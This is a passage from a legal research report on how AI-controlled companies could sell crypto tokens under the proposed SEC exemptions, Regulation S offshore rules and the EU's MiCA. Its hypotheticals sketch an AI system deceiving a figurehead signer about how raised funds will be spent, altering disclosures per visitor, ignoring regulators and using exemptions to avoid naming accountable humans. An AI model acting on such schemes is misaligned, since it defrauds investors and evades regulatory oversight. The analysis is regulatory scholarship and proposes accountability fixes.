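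An AI system could lose the exemption by promoting its token too early. The exemption does not cover offers made before the issuer files Form NOR, and the SEC warns that earlier communications may count as offers. A chatbot that promoted its token while the company was waiting for EDGAR access might therefore violate section 5 before selling any.

### Entities, individuals and groups

Proposed Rule 200(b)(2) would let the issuer be an entity, an individual, or a group of individuals or entities. The SEC explains that a developer with an early-stage project may not have consulted a lawyer or paid to form a company. It quotes a letter from Vanguard Global Holdings LLC about blockchain projects that begin in "garages, home offices, and kitchen tables".

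An AI system could not use this flexibility in its own name, because Form NOR has a space for the names of entities and natural persons, and software is neither. But an AI-controlled LLC is an entity, and the rule does not require an entity to have human owners or officers.

A human operator could instead file as an individual and let an AI system do the work. This would be better for investors, because they would know the operator's name and the operator would be the issuer, with no company to limit the operator's liability.

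If several people or companies issue a token together, every member of the group must sign Form NOR and make the certification, or have an authorised person do so. Each member is responsible for meeting the exemption's conditions. The SEC bases its concept of a group on its rules for shareholders who act together, under which a group can exist without an express agreement.

This could affect an operator who launched a token jointly with an AI-controlled LLC but put only the LLC's name on the form. If a court treated the two as a group, they could lose the exemption because the operator had not signed, and buyers could demand their money back under section 12. The AI system's absence from the form would not matter, because only individuals and entities can belong to a group.

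### The nationality test

The fundraising exemption has two tiers, with limits of $20 million and $75 million in any 12-month period, and Sullivan & Cromwell describe it as modelled on Regulation A. It demands much more than the startup exemption:

| | Startup exemption | Fundraising exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Entity, individual or group from any country | US entity |
| Officers and directors | No condition | A majority of executive officers or directors must be US citizens or residents |
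| Before sales | Issuer files Form NOR | SEC qualifies the offering statement, Form 1-CRYPTO |
| Financial statements | None | Unaudited in Tier 1, audited in Tier 2 |
| Limit for buyers who are not accredited | None | 10 percent of annual income or net worth, whichever is greater |
| Later reports | Yearly website update if anything material changes, and a final report | Annual, half-yearly and current reports |

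Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Exempt Offering Framework* (2026) criticizes the proposal as in some respects almost too similar to existing exemptions. That description fits the fundraising exemption, but the startup exemption has no close equivalent among the existing ways to raise money from the public.

A fundraising issuer must also keep more than half its assets in the United States and administer its business principally there. The SEC took these tests from its definition of a foreign private issuer. It expects them to help the agency and investors pursue an issuer that commits fraud.

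The nationality test assumes that the issuer has human officers or directors, because software has no citizenship and no residence in the ordinary sense. An LLC with no officers could say that none of its officers was foreign, but it could not show that most were American. A figurehead would solve this problem, because a sole executive officer who is a US citizen counts as a majority whether or not he decides anything. The asset test could be harder to apply, since tokens in a wallet controlled by software have no obvious location.

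The startup exemption has no such conditions. A company formed abroad, with no officers and no office, could meet its eligibility rule.

### Could an AI-controlled LLC complete the forms truthfully?

To use the fundraising exemption, an AI-controlled company would need humans in the usual posts, because Form 1-CRYPTO requires essentially the same signatures as a registration statement. A figurehead could again provide all the signatures.

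Form NOR is much easier to sign, because an officer or "any other duly authorized person", such as an outside lawyer, can do it. After reasonable inquiry and to the best of their knowledge and belief, the signer certifies that the form is true and complete. On the same basis, they certify in the first person ("I intend to fulfill") that they intend to complete, within four years, the essential managerial efforts promised to investors.

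Suppose the LLC that wanted to sell $10 million of tokens to build a marketplace for computing power reduces the offering to $5 million to qualify. Its figurehead can check the company's name and website in a few minutes, but he won't build the marketplace himself. His certification makes sense only if "I" means the LLC he signs for, and the LLC's intention would have to come from the AI system's plans. If the system showed him a realistic schedule and budget, and he had no reason to doubt them, he could probably sign honestly. If it secretly planned to spend the money on something else, the certification would be wrong without his knowing it, and whether he had made a reasonable inquiry would matter a great deal.

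The SEC asks whether signers should instead certify only that they know about the four-year limit. A figurehead could truthfully certify that for almost any project, so investors would learn very little from it.

The website disclosure must describe the material aspects of the issuer's management and its "related persons". Related persons include founders, promoters, employees, affiliates, directors, officers, consultants, contractors and advisers, together with their immediate families. The SEC wants investors to know about them because they can most influence the project's outcome. An AI system that makes every decision has more influence than any of them, but it would not obviously be a related person, since the list seems to assume people and companies.

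The word "management" is not limited in this way. An LLC could hardly describe its management truthfully without mentioning the software that runs it. The disclosure must also cover the mechanisms and permissions for changing the token or its network, so it would include an AI system that held the controlling keys. The risk section must be specific to the issuer, which would make AI control hard to omit.

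An AI-controlled LLC could therefore complete the startup disclosure truthfully by stating that software manages it and describing the founder who set it up and left. Form D lists promoters only from the past five years, but the new definition of related persons has no time limit for founders. But the issuer may leave out information that is unknown or not reasonably available, so if the founder had hidden their identity from the company's records, buyers might learn only that the company had a founder.

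Humans could also hand control to an AI system after the SEC had qualified a fundraising offering. The issuer must report a change of control, identify the "persons" who acquired control, and report the departure of its principal officers. If the same figurehead stayed in office but started following the AI system's instructions, the form's wording might not require a report, although the next annual report would still have to describe management accurately.

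### One use for each token

An issuer and its affiliates could use the startup exemption only once for the same token or a substantially similar one. The SEC's example of substantially similar tokens is two that have different names but identical functions, and whose networks or applications also function identically. Without this condition, an issuer could restart the four-year period or split a large offering among affiliated companies.

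If Alder raised $5 million with a file-storage token, its affiliates could not use the exemption to sell a copy of that token. Under SEC rules, companies under common control are affiliates, so Cedar, which the same AI system runs, might be barred. Cedar could argue that only a person can control a company, but the SEC could reasonably reply that the definition does not require the common controller to be a person.

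Cedar could still sell a token that worked differently. The SEC worries that the condition may hamper serial entrepreneurs, who may need years to develop a new project. An AI system might design one in days. It would probably need a separate company for each project, because the $5 million limit appears to apply to everything an issuer has raised under the exemption. Ten companies, each with a distinct token, could raise up to $50 million in total if they found enough buyers.

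### After four years

The issuer must file a transition report, Form TR, within four years of filing Form NOR. If it has completed the promised work or permanently stopped, and does not intend to make new promises, it certifies this and explains why. Under a related safe harbor, the SEC would then treat the token as no longer subject to an investment contract. An issuer that has not finished instead describes the project's status and its plans. Either way, its duty to update the disclosure ends, and neither the SEC nor its staff has to review the report.

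The LLC could make the certification even if an AI system kept maintaining the marketplace, because the SEC does not treat maintaining or improving a working network as essential managerial effort. Making the certification would be much harder if the LLC had promised buyers that the AI would keep finding profitable investments for them, since that work has no natural end.

### Should the SEC narrow eligibility?

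The SEC asked whether it should limit the startup exemption to entities, require those entities to be formed in the United States, or apply the fundraising exemption's nationality and location tests. It also asked about limiting how much each individual may invest. Other questions could lead to a more accommodating exemption. For example, the SEC asked whether decentralised unincorporated nonprofit associations can name a place of formation, and whether to change the form if they cannot.

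Limiting the exemption to entities would not exclude an AI-controlled LLC, but it would stop human operators from filing in their own names. The nationality test would be a greater obstacle because it would require the LLC to have at least one human officer or director.

The SEC also asks whether issuers with no main office should give a different address, such as that of an agent who accepts legal papers. This would help buyers, because Form NOR, unlike Form D, does not appoint the SEC's Secretary to accept papers for the issuer. Without such an address, a buyer might struggle to start a lawsuit against an LLC with no office and no officers.

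The SEC also asks how anyone would prove what an issuer's website showed on the day of a sale. This would be harder with an AI issuer, which could rewrite its disclosure every hour or show different versions to different visitors. Requiring the issuer to file the disclosure on EDGAR would create a dated copy at little cost.

In letters sent before the SEC wrote the proposal, the venture capital firm a16z and the crypto exchange Coinbase both called for limits on sales by insiders. The letter from a16z argued that holders are at greatest risk while the original development team controls the token and its network. The proposal would require disclosure of any such limits, not impose them, but the SEC asked whether it should set a minimum holding period. A holding period for related persons might not stop an AI system from selling tokens in a wallet that belonged to none of them.

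### Onshore issuers and lighter checks

The SEC argues that legal uncertainty has pushed crypto projects abroad, leaving American investors with fewer choices or weaker protection. A cheap legal way to raise money gives honest issuers a reason to file. Their filings would give the SEC a name, contact details, a signed certification and a project description to use in a fraud case, which is more than buyers get from an anonymous token sale.

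But the startup exemption does not require the issuer to be based in the United States. A foreign company with a foreign signatory could use it, and an American court's judgment might be as hard to collect as before. The conditions meant to help with this problem apply only to the larger exemption.

American issuers would also face fewer checks than they do now. A company can already raise $5 million from the public through Regulation Crowdfunding, but it must use an intermediary, pass accounting checks and limit how much small investors put in. The startup exemption would drop all three requirements, and the proposal would stop states from requiring registration. The proposal would keep the bad-actor rules, but it takes the list of who they cover from Regulation A, and that list does not include software.

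The crowdfunding limit renews every year, so a successful issuer could eventually raise more through crowdfunding. But crypto-related crowdfunding offerings have raised only $545,300 on average, according to the SEC, so $5 million over four years would be ample for most. DealMaker, which commented on an earlier plan for a token exemption, feared that entrepreneurs would abandon crowdfunding and Regulation A for token sales with less disclosure. An AI-controlled company would have another reason to switch, since it would no longer have to persuade a portal to accept it.

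The tradeoff seems worthwhile when a known developer would otherwise sell from abroad, but much less so when buyers cannot tell who, if anyone, is responsible for the project. The SEC could reduce that risk without adding much cost by requiring issuers to state on Form NOR which humans can direct the project or shut it down, or that no human can.

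## Can an issuer avoid United States rules by selling offshore?

Under the SEC's *Regulation S* (1990), a company that meets certain conditions can sell securities outside the United States without registering them, because the rule treats sales abroad as falling outside section 5 of the Securities Act. The issuer does not have to file a notice or check its managers for past misconduct, and no human has to sign anything for the SEC. An AI-controlled company could therefore avoid nearly every American requirement that calls for a person. It would still have to keep Americans out of the offering, and Regulation S would not give it permission to sell in any other country.

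### The basic conditions

Every issuer that relies on Regulation S must meet two conditions. The first is that the sale is an "offshore transaction". The issuer may not offer the securities to anyone in the United States, and the buyer must be abroad when placing the order, or the seller must reasonably believe that the buyer is abroad. Trades on the physical floor of an established foreign exchange also qualify. A sale aimed at an identifiable group of Americans abroad, such as soldiers stationed overseas, does not count as offshore.

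The second condition bars the issuer, its distributors, their affiliates and anyone acting for them from making "directed selling efforts" in the United States, meaning anything that could reasonably be expected to prepare the American market for the securities. An AI system that paid a promoter in Miami to praise its shares would probably break this condition.

Some offerings must also exclude "U.S. persons" for a time. An individual is a U.S. person if they reside in the United States, regardless of citizenship, so an American living in Paris is not one.

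### Why a new foreign company has it easier

Rule 903 sorts offerings into three categories. Mayer Brown's *What's the Deal?* (2022) explains that Category 1 is for securities that are least likely to flow back into the United States. It has no conditions beyond the basic two. The other categories add a "distribution compliance period", during which the issuer and its distributors may not sell to U.S. persons unless they register the sale or find another exemption:

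| Seller and security | Category | Compliance period |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign company, shares or notes | 1 | None |
| Foreign company with a substantial US market for its shares, reporting to the SEC | 2 | 40 days |
| Foreign company with a substantial US market for its shares, not reporting | 3 | One year |
| US company reporting to the SEC, shares | 3 | Six months |
| US company not reporting, shares | 3 | One year |
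| US company, notes | 2 or 3 | 40 days |

A new foreign company normally qualifies for Category 1 because its shares have not traded yet and so have no substantial US market. The US market is substantial only if US exchanges and quotation systems are the largest market for the shares, or if they handle at least 20 percent of trading and no single foreign country handles 55 percent or more. Under SEC (2009) guidance, the issuer determines its category when it makes the offering, and later changes do not alter the compliance period for securities already issued.

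A U.S. company selling shares abroad must have each buyer certify that they are not a U.S. person and agree to resell only as the rules allow. The shares must carry a warning, and the company must refuse to record any transfer that breaks the rules. In 1998, after dishonest sellers had abused the rules, the SEC extended the compliance period for these shares to one year, though it had proposed two. It left foreign companies' shares out of the change to avoid disrupting their normal practice (SEC 1998).

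A company formed abroad generally counts as foreign unless US residents hold most of its votes and it also has another strong American connection, such as having most of its assets or its principal administration in the United States. If the company has no shareholders, there are no votes for US residents to hold, so the definition, read literally, would treat it as foreign even if an AI system ran the whole business from servers in Virginia. The SEC could invoke a note that denies Regulation S to any "plan or scheme to evade" registration, but it would have to show that the arrangement was such a scheme.

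Tokens do not fit well into the categories of Regulation S, which treats every security that is not equity as debt. In its proposed crypto rules, the SEC takes the view that the contracts they cover are not equity. If that view also applied under Regulation S, a Delaware LLC selling such tokens abroad would face a 40-day period instead of a year. But it would have to issue them initially as a temporary global security, a device designed for bonds. A token that paid a share of profits would probably count as equity anyway.

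### Can the securities come back?

Regulation S covers only the sale abroad. Any later resale in the United States must be registered or exempt. Ordinary investors can usually resell without registration, because the Securities Act exempts sales by people who are not issuers, underwriters or dealers. An investor who bought the securities to resell them to Americans could count as an underwriter and lose that exemption.

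Shares that US companies sell offshore are also "restricted securities", and they stay restricted even if one foreign buyer resells them to another. Reselling them in the United States usually requires a holding period of six months if the company reports to the SEC and a year if it does not.

A long sale can lengthen the wait because the compliance period in a continuous offering starts only when the distribution is complete. If an American company sold shares abroad for 11 months, its first buyers could wait almost two years for the period to end.

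Software could enforce some of these limits well. A token's code can block transfers to wallets the issuer has not approved, which a printed warning on a share certificate cannot do. But most token sellers want their tokens to circulate freely, and the SEC considers it typically impractical to limit token sales to people in one geographic location.

### What must a website do to exclude Americans?

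Anyone can open a public website, so the SEC had to decide when an online offer takes place in the United States. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Use of Internet Web Sites* (1998) made the answer depend on whether the offer targets Americans. A foreign issuer generally avoids targeting them by doing two things:

- It displays a prominent notice that the offer is only for people in other countries. A notice that the offer is not open "where illegal" is too vague.
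- It takes reasonable steps to prevent sales to U.S. persons, such as asking for a postal address or telephone number before selling.

The SEC expects more from a US issuer than from a foreign one. A US issuer must keep the offer behind a password or similar barrier and give access only to people who have shown that they are not U.S. persons. It cannot rely only on what they say about where they live. Insights (2025), a journal for securities lawyers, still presented this distinction between US and foreign issuers as the governing approach in April 2025.

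If an American lies to get past adequate safeguards, the SEC does not treat the offer as having targeted the United States. The issuer loses this protection if it had a warning, such as a US taxpayer number or payment from an American bank. It should then ask for further evidence, such as a passport. A token seller that accepts only crypto-assets never sees a bank's name, so it would miss one of the clearest warnings the SEC had in mind.

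The 1998 guidance treats emails differently from web pages because the sender chooses the recipients and must work out which are in the United States. A chatbot falls between the two, because the visitor starts the conversation but the chatbot then promotes the offering to that visitor alone. If she mentions that she lives in Ohio, the company would have trouble arguing that it had no warning, since the remark would be in its own records.

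Token sellers now commonly ask buyers to declare where they live and use geofencing to block internet connections that appear to come from particular countries. Some also check identity documents. The definition of a U.S. person depends on where the buyer lives. An identity check can provide evidence of this, while geofencing estimates where the connection comes from.

### Block.one

The best-known failed attempt was by Block.one, a Cayman Islands company that sold 900 million tokens between June 2017 and June 2018. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *The SEC Continues Its Enforcement Streak Against Unregistered Token Offerings* (2019), buyers paid ether worth over $4 billion. Block.one blocked American internet addresses from its sale page, and its purchase agreement declared any sale to a U.S. person void. The SEC's *In the Matter of Block.one* (2019) found that Americans bought tokens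 directly from the website anyway, because the company never established whether buyers were U.S. persons.

Block.one had also undermined its own precautions. It promoted itself at a New York conference in May 2017 and advertised its software on a billboard in Times Square. Its founders sought American buyers on social media. Within a week of the first sale, the tokens began trading on online platforms, some of them open to Americans, and the company did nothing to prevent such resales. The case therefore does not settle whether geofencing and a contractual ban would have been enough for a foreign company that stayed out of the American market.

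Block.one settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $24 million, about 0.6 percent of what it had raised. A company that expected a similar penalty might decide that careful screening was not worth the lost sales. Telegram fared much worse. The court's order blocked delivery of its Gram tokens even to foreign buyers, who had provided most of the money.

The SEC did not publish how many Americans got past Block.one's geofence, and there seems to be no good public measurement of how well geofencing works in token sales generally. Firms that sell location data often advertise that they identify the right country more than 99 percent of the time, but that is a share of connections and cannot be converted into the share of American residents a seller keeps out.

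### Fraud law after *Morrison*

Regulation S does not limit the laws against fraud. Before 2010, federal courts generally heard securities fraud cases with a foreign element if substantial conduct or effects occurred in the United States.

The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia and sued over an alleged fraud at its mortgage-servicing business in Florida. The Court held that the main antifraud provision, which Rule 10b-5 implements, covers only securities listed on American exchanges and domestic transactions in other securities. The investors lost because they had bought their shares abroad, even though the alleged deception took place in Florida.

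Less than a month later, Congress gave federal courts power to hear fraud cases brought by the SEC or the Justice Department under the older tests. The government can sue if significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States, even when every buyer is foreign, or if conduct abroad has a foreseeable and substantial effect at home. The provision has a drafting problem because it expands the courts' jurisdiction, whereas *Morrison* concerned what the law prohibits. In *SEC v. Scoville* (2019), a federal appeals court nevertheless held that Congress had clearly meant to restore the older tests for government cases. The defendant was accused of running a Ponzi scheme from Utah, and about 90 percent of his customers lived abroad.

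Suppose an AI-controlled Cayman company uses servers in Virginia to write a false whitepaper and sells $10 million of tokens to people in Brazil. The SEC could argue that the company took significant steps in Virginia. The company would reply that the location of its rented cloud servers is incidental. This reply is weaker if the AI system made all the company's decisions on those servers, because no other place would be a more plausible location for the fraud. The Brazilian buyers could not sue under Rule 10b-5 unless their purchases counted as domestic transactions.

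An issuer that claims to have no location may still be subject to United States rules. In *Williams v. Binance* (2024), buyers sued a crypto exchange that denied having a headquarters anywhere. A federal appeals court in New York let the case proceed, partly because the buyers had placed their orders from the United States and the exchange had allegedly matched trades on servers there.

### The buyer's country still has rules

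If the same company used no American servers and attracted no American buyers, the SEC would probably have no case. But Brazil also requires registration or an exemption for public offers of securities, and the company would have to comply or risk action there. Regulation S removes only the American registration requirement, so other countries' laws still apply. One route into Category 1, for offerings that a foreign company directs at the residents of a single country, even requires the issuer to follow local law.

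An issuer selling online worldwide may therefore have to satisfy dozens of regulators. Britain restricts the marketing of crypto-assets to its consumers even when the seller is abroad, and the European Union has its own rules for public offers. An AI system could research all these laws cheaply and block buyers from the strictest countries, but each exclusion would shrink its market, and the strictest countries often have the most money to invest. The system might instead ignore smaller regulators, expecting them to have few ways to pursue it.

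### The Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Singapore

The issuer must also obey the law of the place where it is formed. Token issuers have often chosen the three places below, which differ in whether they require a human director.

**The Cayman Islands** offer the foundation company, which suits projects without owners. It can continue after its last member leaves, which Bayern tried to achieve with an American LLC. It still needs directors, a locally licensed secretary and, once it has no members, a supervisor with the right to vote at its meetings. Under the Virtual Asset (Service Providers) Act, a company that sells new tokens to the public from Cayman must register with the islands' financial regulator, which assesses whether its directors are fit to serve. Since a 2024 amendment, registered businesses have generally needed at least three directors, one of them independent.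 The Act does not treat unadvertised sales to a limited group of preselected buyers as public issuance, and it does not cover tokens that only give access to a service and cannot be transferred.

The British Virgin Islands impose fewer requirements on issuers. Their 2022 law on virtual asset businesses mainly covers firms that provide services to others, so a company selling its own tokens generally falls outside it. An ordinary company there needs only one director, which can be another company. Many projects therefore use a Cayman foundation to oversee development and a British Virgin Islands subsidiary to issue the token. A token that resembles a share or bond may still fall under the territory's securities law.

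**Singapore** is the most demanding of the three. Every company must have at least one director who ordinarily lives there, and all directors must be human adults. An issuer must publish a prospectus only if its token is a security or a similar investment product and no exemption applies. The exemptions include offers of up to S$5 million in 12 months, offers to no more than 50 people in 12 months, and offers to institutional or accredited investors. Singapore has also become a less attractive base for selling to foreigners. Since 30 June 2025, firms there that provide digital token services only to customers abroad have needed a licence, which the regulator has said it will generally not grant. Services limited to tokens used for access or voting do not need this licence.

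An AI-controlled company would need a human director in Singapore. To sell tokens to the public from Cayman, it would need directors who could pass the regulator's assessment. The British Virgin Islands' rule on directors would not by itself require a human, but a company there must have a licensed local agent, who has to ask who owns or controls it.

A foreign company may soon have less reason to exclude American investors, because the SEC's proposed startup exemption would be open to foreign issuers. However, Cozen O'Connor's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* warns foreign projects not to assume that the final rule will still cover them.

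## Whom does European Union law require behind a crypto-asset offer?

A token seller that excludes Americans under Regulation S may look for buyers in Europe. The EU's main rules for such sales are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), known as the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since 30 December 2024. MiCA requires a company behind the offer and, in larger public offers, a published list of the company's managers. For most tokens, it does not expressly require any of those managers to be human.

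MiCA covers crypto-assets that existing EU financial law does not. A token that works like a share or a bond is a "financial instrument" and stays under EU securities law, so a token that paid its holders part of a company's fees might fall outside MiCA. Stablecoins have their own, stricter rules. Most of what follows concerns the remaining crypto-assets, which this report calls ordinary tokens.

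### Only a legal person may make an offer

Under Article 4, a "person" may offer ordinary tokens to the public in the EU only if that person is a legal person, draws up a disclosure document called a white paper, sends it to a national regulator and publishes it. An offer is any communication that gives someone enough information about the token and the terms to decide whether to buy.

The rule excludes individuals who sell in their own names. A programmer in Lisbon would have to form a company before selling tokens, whereas an AI-controlled company already meets the condition. The reason given in MiCA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, is proper monitoring and supervision. A company's registered address helps a regulator find it, but an individual who sold tokens directly would be personally liable.

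The company does not have to be European. A company with no office or branch in the EU can notify the regulator of the country where it first plans to offer the token. Glauberman, Juskin and Alijev (2026), in *Study*, identified 431 independent token projects in the EU's registers in February 2026. At least 269 of the projects had head offices outside the EU, including 88 in the British Virgin Islands, which allow corporate directors. The three researchers are partners at LegalBison, which sells licensing help to crypto businesses.

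### What must the white paper disclose?

Annex I of MiCA, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reproduces on its website, requires these details about the offeror:

- its name, legal form, registered address, registration date and identification number
- a phone number and email address, and how many days investors will wait for an answer
- its parent company, if it has one
- the identity, business address and function of each member of its management body
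- its business, and its financial condition over the past three years or since registration

If another company issued the token, the white paper must give similar details about that company and its managers. It must also list everyone involved in carrying out the project, such as advisers and developers.

MiCA's definition of the management body includes "the persons who effectively direct the business". As with the SEC's forms, a human who secretly ran the company would belong on the list of members, but an AI system would not. The company would still have to mention the system elsewhere in the white paper, because the paper must describe the risks of the offer and the project and may not contain material omissions.

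The management body must state that, to the best of its knowledge, the information is fair, clear and not misleading. The statement comes from the body as a whole, and Article 6 does not require individual signatures. Annex I does not require the finances to be audited.

### Notification is not approval

The offeror must send the white paper to the regulator at least 20 working days before publishing it, with an explanation of why the token is not a stablecoin or a financial instrument. Article 8 forbids regulators from requiring prior approval of the white paper, because legislators wanted to avoid an undue administrative burden. The first page must warn readers that no authority has approved the document. ESMA's web page *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)*, which hosts the EU register, repeats the warning for every white paper listed there.

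Regulators can demand changes, and can suspend or prohibit an offer that breaks the rules. If they do nothing, the offer can go ahead in all 27 member states. An AI-controlled company could therefore reach the whole EU market about a month after finishing its white paper.

The firm that holds buyers' payments is the outsider most likely to ask about the people in charge. In an offer with a time limit, a bank or an authorised crypto custodian must hold what buyers pay. In an open-ended offer, the bank or custodian must hold the payments until the buyers' 14-day right to withdraw has expired. Both kinds of firm must follow EU anti-money-laundering rules, which require them to find out who owns or controls their customer.

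### Which exemptions keep the legal-person rule?

Some offers do not need a white paper. Article 4 exempts them in two different ways, and only one of these also removes the requirement that the offeror be a legal person:

| Exempt offer | Must the offeror still be a legal person? |
|---|---|
| To fewer than 150 people in each member state | Yes |
| For no more than €1 million in the EU over 12 months | Yes |
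| Only to qualified investors, broadly institutions and large companies | Yes |
| Free tokens | No |
| Tokens created as a reward for maintaining a blockchain | No |
| Tokens that give access to an existing good or service | No |
| Tokens usable only within a limited network of merchants | No |

For the first three, Article 4(2) removes the duties to draw up, notify and publish a white paper but still requires the offeror to be a legal person. For the others, Article 4(3) removes all the requirements in the part of MiCA that covers ordinary tokens.

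The 150-person exemption has no limit on the amount raised. A company could make an offer to 149 people in each of the 27 member states, or 4,023 in total. If one in ten of them spent €10,000, the company would raise about €4 million. But the 150-person threshold applies to everyone who receives the offer, not just those who buy, so an offer on a public website would exceed it.

Giving tokens away raises no money directly, and a token does not count as free if recipients must provide personal data or anything else of value. An AI system could give away half its tokens and sell the rest once they became popular, but the sale would be a separate offer that needed its own exemption or a white paper.

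The exemption for existing services is more useful for raising money. An AI system that already ran a translation service could sell tokens for future translations, and MiCA's rules on offers would not require a company behind the sale. Ordinary consumer protection law would still apply.

An offeror loses all these exemptions if it announces a plan to have the token traded on a platform. According to the European Commission's answer in ESMA's *Exemption from white paper requirements when offering a crypto-asset* (2025), only trading on a platform established in the EU counts. An issuer could therefore use an exemption in the EU and list the token on a platform established elsewhere.

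### Who is liable for a misleading white paper?

Under Article 15, the offeror and the members of its administrative, management or supervisory body are liable for losses that holders suffer because a white paper was incomplete, unfair, unclear or misleading. Contract terms that exclude this liability have no effect.

A figurehead director is in some ways worse off than under section 11 of the US Securities Act, because Article 15 contains no defence for careful investigation. But a token holder has to present evidence that relying on the information in the white paper affected their decision to buy, sell or exchange the token. Someone who never read the offering document would struggle to do that, but could usually still sue under section 11.

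Article 15 does not mention people who control the offeror from outside its management. If the only director is another company, that company is liable as a member of the management body, but the text does not extend liability to the humans behind it. National law may allow other claims.

Article 15 creates liability only for what a white paper contains, so it does not apply to an exempt offer made without one. An AI-controlled company could therefore raise €900,000 without naming its managers or exposing them to Article 15 claims.

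### Stricter rules for stablecoins

MiCA has much stricter rules for stablecoins, which it divides into two types. E-money tokens track the value of a single official currency, and only a bank or an authorised electronic money institution may issue them. Asset-referenced tokens track the value of anything else, such as gold or a basket of currencies. Issuers of these tokens, other than banks, generally need authorisation and must be based in the EU.

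An applicant for that authorisation must prove that:

- no member of its management body has a relevant criminal record or penalty
- the members collectively have the knowledge, skills and experience to manage the issuer
- they will commit enough time to the job
- anyone with at least 10 percent of the capital or votes also has a clean record

The regulator must refuse authorisation if there are objective grounds to think that the managers might threaten the issuer's sound management. A figurehead who spent an hour a month signing documents would fail simply for committing too little time. Experienced managers who did whatever an AI system recommended might pass, unless the regulator asked how they reached their decisions.

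The procedure can take up to 130 working days, or about six months, not counting pauses for missing information. Issuers of asset-referenced tokens worth no more than €5 million on average are exempt from authorisation but still need a white paper. MiCA applies the same rules to algorithmic stablecoins, so an issuer cannot avoid them by automating the mechanism that keeps the price stable.

### What if nobody can identify the issuer?

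Recital 22 excludes tokens with "no identifiable issuer" from the rules on offers. The usual example is Bitcoin, which no company issues. Another recital describes issuers as entities that control a token's creation. Cahill's *Crypto-asset Issuances and Offers to the Public* (2025), a law firm article, concludes that this in effect exempts decentralised protocols.

The Commission confirmed the exclusion on 18 February 2026, in its answer to ESMA's *Application of Title II requirements to CASPs operating a trading platform* (2025). (CASPs are crypto-asset service providers.) If a token has no identifiable issuer, nobody has to publish a white paper for it, even when a trading platform lists it. The platform must still check whether the token has an identifiable issuer.

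Johannes Wirtz, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, criticises this reading in an article for Conventus Law. Recitals do not bind courts, and none of MiCA's articles contains the exclusion. The duty to publish a white paper falls on the offeror, who could write one without knowing who created the token. It is also unclear whether an issuer who conceals their identity counts as unidentifiable or just unidentified. The creators of most meme coins conceal their identities, so the Commission may be rewarding concealment. Wirtz's argument about the offeror seems strong, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

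An AI-controlled company that issues tokens openly gets no benefit from recital 22, because anyone can identify it. But a token that an AI system creates and sells from its own wallet arguably has no issuer if the system is not "a natural or legal person, or other undertaking", which is how MiCA defines an issuer. Article 4 would not bind such a system either, because the article applies only to a "person".

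A regulator could argue that whoever deployed the system controls the token's creation, since MiCA also covers activities that people or companies control indirectly. Or it could call the AI system an undertaking, a term that EU competition law uses for any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status. The sale would then be unlawful, because an undertaking that is not a legal person may not make an offer. The regulator would still need somebody to act against.

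### When a platform writes the white paper

If a trading platform lists a token on its own initiative and nobody has published the white paper that MiCA requires, the platform must produce it. A platform can also agree in writing to produce the white paper for an applicant who wants a token listed. The platform and the members of its management body are then liable for the contents. The applicant remains responsible for any misleading information it gave the platform, and it must still be a legal person, because the agreement cannot transfer that requirement.

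Buyers then have an authorised firm to sue, and the firm has to look into the issuer's experience and reputation before listing the token. Glauberman and colleagues report that the exchange Kraken had filed 131 white papers in Ireland by February 2026, but they doubt that exchanges would file one for a new project that has not yet attracted much business. Even if an exchange did, a company selling new tokens to the public would still need a white paper for its own offer.

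Firms other than platforms also file white papers for other people's tokens. A German compliance company had filed 80, including one for Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), the token that the Truth Terminal bot promoted. The EU register therefore contains a white paper for a token whose creator is unknown.

### Fully decentralised services

Recital 22 also excludes services that operate "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". The exclusion applies to services such as running an exchange, not to offering a token. In an answer dated 21 May 2026, the Commission told ESMA that listing a token on a decentralised exchange in the EU could amount to a public offer. An AI-controlled company therefore could not count on avoiding Article 4 by selling its tokens through such an exchange.

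National regulators decide case by case whether a service is fully decentralised. An exchange run by a single AI system would have a weak claim to that status, because the system would stand between buyers and sellers. The recital's phrase "any intermediary" could cover software more easily than the SEC's test of control by a person or entity could.

### Practice since the rules took effect

*Asset-Class Specific Sustainability Disclosure* (Gallersdörfer, Klaaßen et al., 2026) examines the EU register as of 3 July 2026. Ireland had received 340 white papers for ordinary tokens, Malta 155 and Germany 141. Nobody had registered an asset-referenced token. EU-wide totals depend on the counting method. Glauberman and colleagues found 741 white papers in February, but a version of their analysis on the Global Law Experts website gives 484.

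Public enforcement has been uneven. Italy's regulator had reported 55 of the 57 non-compliant entities listed in the register in February. That list covers service providers, so it does not show how often regulators challenge a white paper.

Firms that provided crypto services under older national laws could continue without MiCA authorisation until 1 July 2026 at the latest. In its *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026), ESMA told unauthorised firms to complete their wind-down plans by then. A week before the deadline, Euronews published *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit the market* (2026). On 3 July, 282 firms had authorisation. Finance Magnates' *Germany Leads MiCA Register With 22% of CASP Entities* counted 323 active firms in the 18 August register. An AI-controlled company now has fewer lightly supervised custodians and platforms to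 choose from in the EU.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed that ESMA directly supervise certain significant crypto service providers, and in 2026 it consulted on a wider review of MiCA. The supervision proposal, which was not yet law when Gallersdörfer and colleagues wrote in September, would not change who may offer tokens.

### Does "legal person" imply a human?

Suppose a memberless American LLC of the kind Bayern describes wants to sell €5 million of ordinary tokens in the EU. MiCA does not define "legal person", and a European regulator might well accept an LLC that is valid under its home state's law. The white paper would be a greater obstacle, because the LLC has no management body to list or to make the required statement. A regulator could suspend the offer for that reason.

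The LLC could try to solve this by appointing another company as its manager. MiCA leaves the appointment of managers to national law and does not require members of the management body to be natural persons. If the law where the LLC was formed allowed a corporate manager, the white paper's list of managers might include no humans.

If the LLC sold only €900,000 of tokens, it would not need the white paper, and MiCA would not require it to name any manager. The term "legal person" therefore does not imply that a human being is involved. However, some countries' company laws require a human director, and the bank or custodian holding the buyers' money would have to ask who was behind the LLC.

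## Can the people behind a company be found?

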